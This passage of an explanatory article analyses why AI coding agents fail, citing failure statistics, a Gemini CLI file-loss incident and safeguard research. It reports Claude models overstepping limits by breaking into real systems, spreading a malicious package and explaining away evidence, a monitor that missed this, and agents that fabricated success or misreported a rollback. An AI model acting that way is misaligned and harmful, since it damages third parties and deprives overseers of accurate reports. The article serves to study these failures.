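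In each failed run, the annotators marked three points: the decisive error, the step after which the agent never got back on course, and the first visible sign of trouble. The median failed run had 27 steps. Half of the decisive errors occurred by step 7, half of the runs were beyond recovery by about step 12, and the median first sign came at about step 16. The annotators knew how each run ended, so "beyond recovery" means only that the agent didn't recover.

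They also sorted the decisive errors by cause:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Acted on an unverified assumption about the task or environment | 30.7% |
| Lacked knowledge of the subject, tool or interface | 24.0% |
| Ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Carried out a reasonable plan badly | 8.8% |
| Met an obstacle in the environment | 8.8% |
| Misread output | 4.4% |
| Continued despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
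| Acted before basic checks | 3.7% |
| Other | 0.6% |

Unverified assumptions, misread output and ignored evidence come closest to a wrong picture of the system, and they add up to 39%. Zhao and colleagues observe that after an agent makes a false assumption, its later reasoning stays consistent with that assumption. Checking the agent's statements against each other therefore wouldn't reveal the mistake, as with Set A in the aliasing example.

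One of their cases shows how a mistake about execution can start such a run. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder and a user group, and ran this command:

```sh
mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research
```

Gemini ran a command that joined `mkdir` to `sudo` with `&&`, and the shell returned `sudo: not found`. Gemini concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder and built everything somewhere else. But the shell runs the command after `&&` only if the one before it succeeds, so the error meant that `mkdir` had worked and the folder existed. Zhao and colleagues classify this failure as a false assumption, but an agent that applied the rule for `&&` would have avoided it. Some of the failures in that category may therefore come from misunderstanding what code does.

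An error doesn't usually make a run fail by itself. Among the 610 successful runs, 71% recovered from at least one error. If we count those runs together with all the failed ones, agents recovered and succeeded in about 27% of the runs that contained an error, though the errors in successful runs may have been milder. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, while failed attempts took 12.

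Agents saw signs of error in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. They responded in time to at least one sign in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. This could mean that ignoring evidence causes failure, or that harder tasks produce signs that are harder to interpret.

Misplaced effort mostly came later. In 24% of failed runs, the agent detected a problem but kept trying to fix the wrong thing. These runs accounted for 39% of all steps taken after recovery had become impossible.

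### Do better simulators make better agents?

There is little evidence so far that poor simulation causes most failures. If it did, models that predict execution well should also be better agents, but execution traces greatly improved output prediction in Meta's 8-billion-parameter models without changing their SWE-bench scores.

Two larger models show a similar split. CWM and Qwen3-32B were equally good at judging whether short programs stop, but CWM fixes 53.9% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, while Qwen3-32B fixed 14.8% in the runs that Kim and colleagues analyzed. The harnesses differed, and judging whether a program stops is only one kind of simulation. Still, a 39-point gap must come mostly from something other than the ability to simulate programs. One reason may be practice with tools, since Meta trained CWM on millions of agent records and Qwen3-32B had trouble using SWE-Agent's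 file tools.

The harness can matter as much as the model. In the runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 19% of tasks in one harness and 40% in another, though its ability to simulate code was presumably the same in both. Each model and harness pair was tested on only 89 tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is too large to be due to chance alone.

Execution skill may still be useful to an agent despite these results. SWE-bench measures the whole job, so a better picture of execution could improve one step without raising the score if another step is the bottleneck. Measures of a model's picture of a program can also be too crude, as with the file-reading score of Mohammadi and colleagues, which predicted success on SWE-bench no better than guessing. A more informative study would ask an agent to predict the result of each command during real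 tasks, then check whether its wrong predictions come just before its decisive errors.

### One ticket with two identifiers

Some mistakes come from a wrong picture of the data, even when the agent understands the code. DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, built more than 15 applications with five coding tools, tested them up to November 2025, and sorted the failures into nine patterns. One example concerns an application that keeps its own copy of tickets from Jira, a system for tracking work. A simplified version might look like this:

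```python
ticket = {"firestore_id": "f81c", "jira_id": "SHOP-12"}

update_jira_status(ticket["firestore_id"], "done")
```

The first identifier belongs to the application's database and the second to Jira. The agent passed the database's identifier to a function that needed Jira's, so the update couldn't find the right ticket.

A model could simulate this line perfectly and still miss the mistake, because `"f81c"` is a valid string and the function accepts strings. Catching it requires knowing which system uses which identifier, and the field names in this example already show that. DAPLab reports that agents misunderstood data models, even ones they had designed themselves. The same agents often wrote code that hid errors to keep the application running, which makes a mistake like this harder to notice. The lab doesn't say how often each pattern occurred, so its work can show that these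 failures happen but not how much they contribute to failures overall.

### A folder that was never there

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security company Cyware, asked Google's Gemini CLI to rename the folder it was working in and move the files to a new one called `anuraag_xyz project`. AI Incident Database's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) describes the incident. The agent pointed out that it couldn't rename the folder it was in and offered to create the new folder first, then move the files.

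| Action | The agent's picture | What happened, according to Gupta |
|---|---|---|
| Create the folder with `mkdir` | the folder exists | the command failed, and there was no folder |
| Run `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"` | the files are in the folder | each file took the folder's name and overwrote the one before |
| Search for the files | they must be in the folder | only the last file was left |

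The agent later told Gupta that the `mkdir` command had "likely failed silently" and that it had misread the moves as successful. In the trade press, Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* relays a Mashable report on the case, and ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* notes that Gupta's GitHub post is no longer online. These accounts are all based on Gupta's own report, so they don't confirm it independently.

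The last step of Gupta's explanation is doubtful. In a Hacker News discussion that frontpage reproduces, one commenter wrote that Windows refuses to move several files to a single name and stops with an error. Another pointed out that overwriting would have left one file with the folder's name, and the log showed none. Gupta had written the analysis with AI's help and admitted to knowing almost nothing about the Windows command line. It is reasonably clear that the agent acted on a folder it had never checked and that Gupta lost the files, but not how they disappeared.

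The uncertainty doesn't affect the main point, because what `move` does depends on the state of the disk. It puts a single file into the destination if that is an existing folder, and renames the file if the destination doesn't exist. A model can know this rule and still predict the wrong result if it is wrong about what is on the disk. Listing the parent folder after `mkdir` probably would have saved the files, but better simulation wouldn't have.

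A run in Zhao and colleagues' data began similarly. GPT-5 had to build a website inside a Git repository, and it tried to enter the repository with a command that searched for a `.git` folder and changed to the directory containing it. The command printed nothing, and GPT-5 treated this as success. It wrote the whole site in the wrong directory and did not detect the problem until 21 steps later, when `git add` failed because it found no repository.

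The researchers describe this as a silent failure, but the shell command may have succeeded. If the search finds nothing, the `dirname` command that GPT-5 used returns `.`, the current directory, and changing to the current directory always succeeds. To notice the problem, an agent would have had to check which directory it was in, not just whether the command had reported an error.

### Evidence that a model explained away

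More checking helps only if the agent accepts what the checks show. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so these models could pursue a goal for that long without losing track of it.

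In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic at first took such statements largely at face value. Its July report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated the incidents as closer to operational failures in which Claude had mistaken real targets for simulated ones, according to the September assessment. The company changed its view after further experiments. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual tool outputs from the incident, without the rest of the run, the copies were much more likely to recognize a real system. They also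 restarted the run from various points, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, combined with recklessness. Gemini CLI apparently never looked for the folder, whereas Mythos 5 had the evidence and interpreted it in the way that let it continue. Gemini CLI was wrong about the state of the system. The Mythos 5 incident resulted at least partly from what the model was willing to do, so a more accurate picture of the system might not have changed the outcome.

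In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized it, the model attacked much less often. In a third, an internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica, and stopped the attack when it discovered the mistake. Reruns suggest that it stopped partly by luck, because it continued the attack in most of them.

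These were exercises in breaking into computers, and Anthropic considers the behavior unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

### Safeguards that fit these failures

The Gemini and GPT-5 cases support checking the state of the system after each action that later steps depend on. The agent should check the result directly, such as whether the folder exists, because a command can succeed without doing what the agent wanted. Checks also need to come early. In 28% of the failed runs Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent spent most of its remaining steps on checks that could no longer change the outcome. The researchers infer the value of early checks from finished runs, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

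An outside monitor is a weaker substitute. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the first part of a run and judge whether it was already lost. Even when given the task's requirements, the monitor caught only 28.8% of the lost runs. Anthropic found that a monitor can also repeat the agent's mistake. Its new offline monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Its live blocking monitors, however, reliably caught these behaviors.

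Since checks and monitors will miss some errors, the steps that matter most should be reversible. Fortune (2026) describes an agent that erased a production system after a setup mistake on a new laptop confused it about what was real and what was safe to delete. The user, Grigorev, recovered the data with help from Amazon support and blamed the loss partly on letting the agent make the changes from start to finish. An agent's statements about recovery aren't reliable either. When Replit's agent deleted a user's database, it said that a rollback was impossible, but ITPro reports that the rollback worked. Vanlightly argues from the Replit and Gemini cases that developers have to design recovery into the system, because the agents that broke something also failed to repair it. Copying Gupta's folder before the first command would have protected the files whatever `move` did.

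Agents should also report when they lack information. Zhao and colleagues found fabricated success in 26% of failed runs, and 84% of it began at or after the point where the run was beyond recovery. In one application that DAPLab built, the agent used a placeholder instead of asking for a real access key, and the user saw an invented summary when the request failed. In other experiments, training and a tool for handing over blocked tasks have both reduced this kind of guessing. Neither would have helped Gemini CLI, which hadn't detected that a fact was missing, or stopped Mythos 5, whose exercise needed a barrier that didn't depend on the model's judgment. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as planned.
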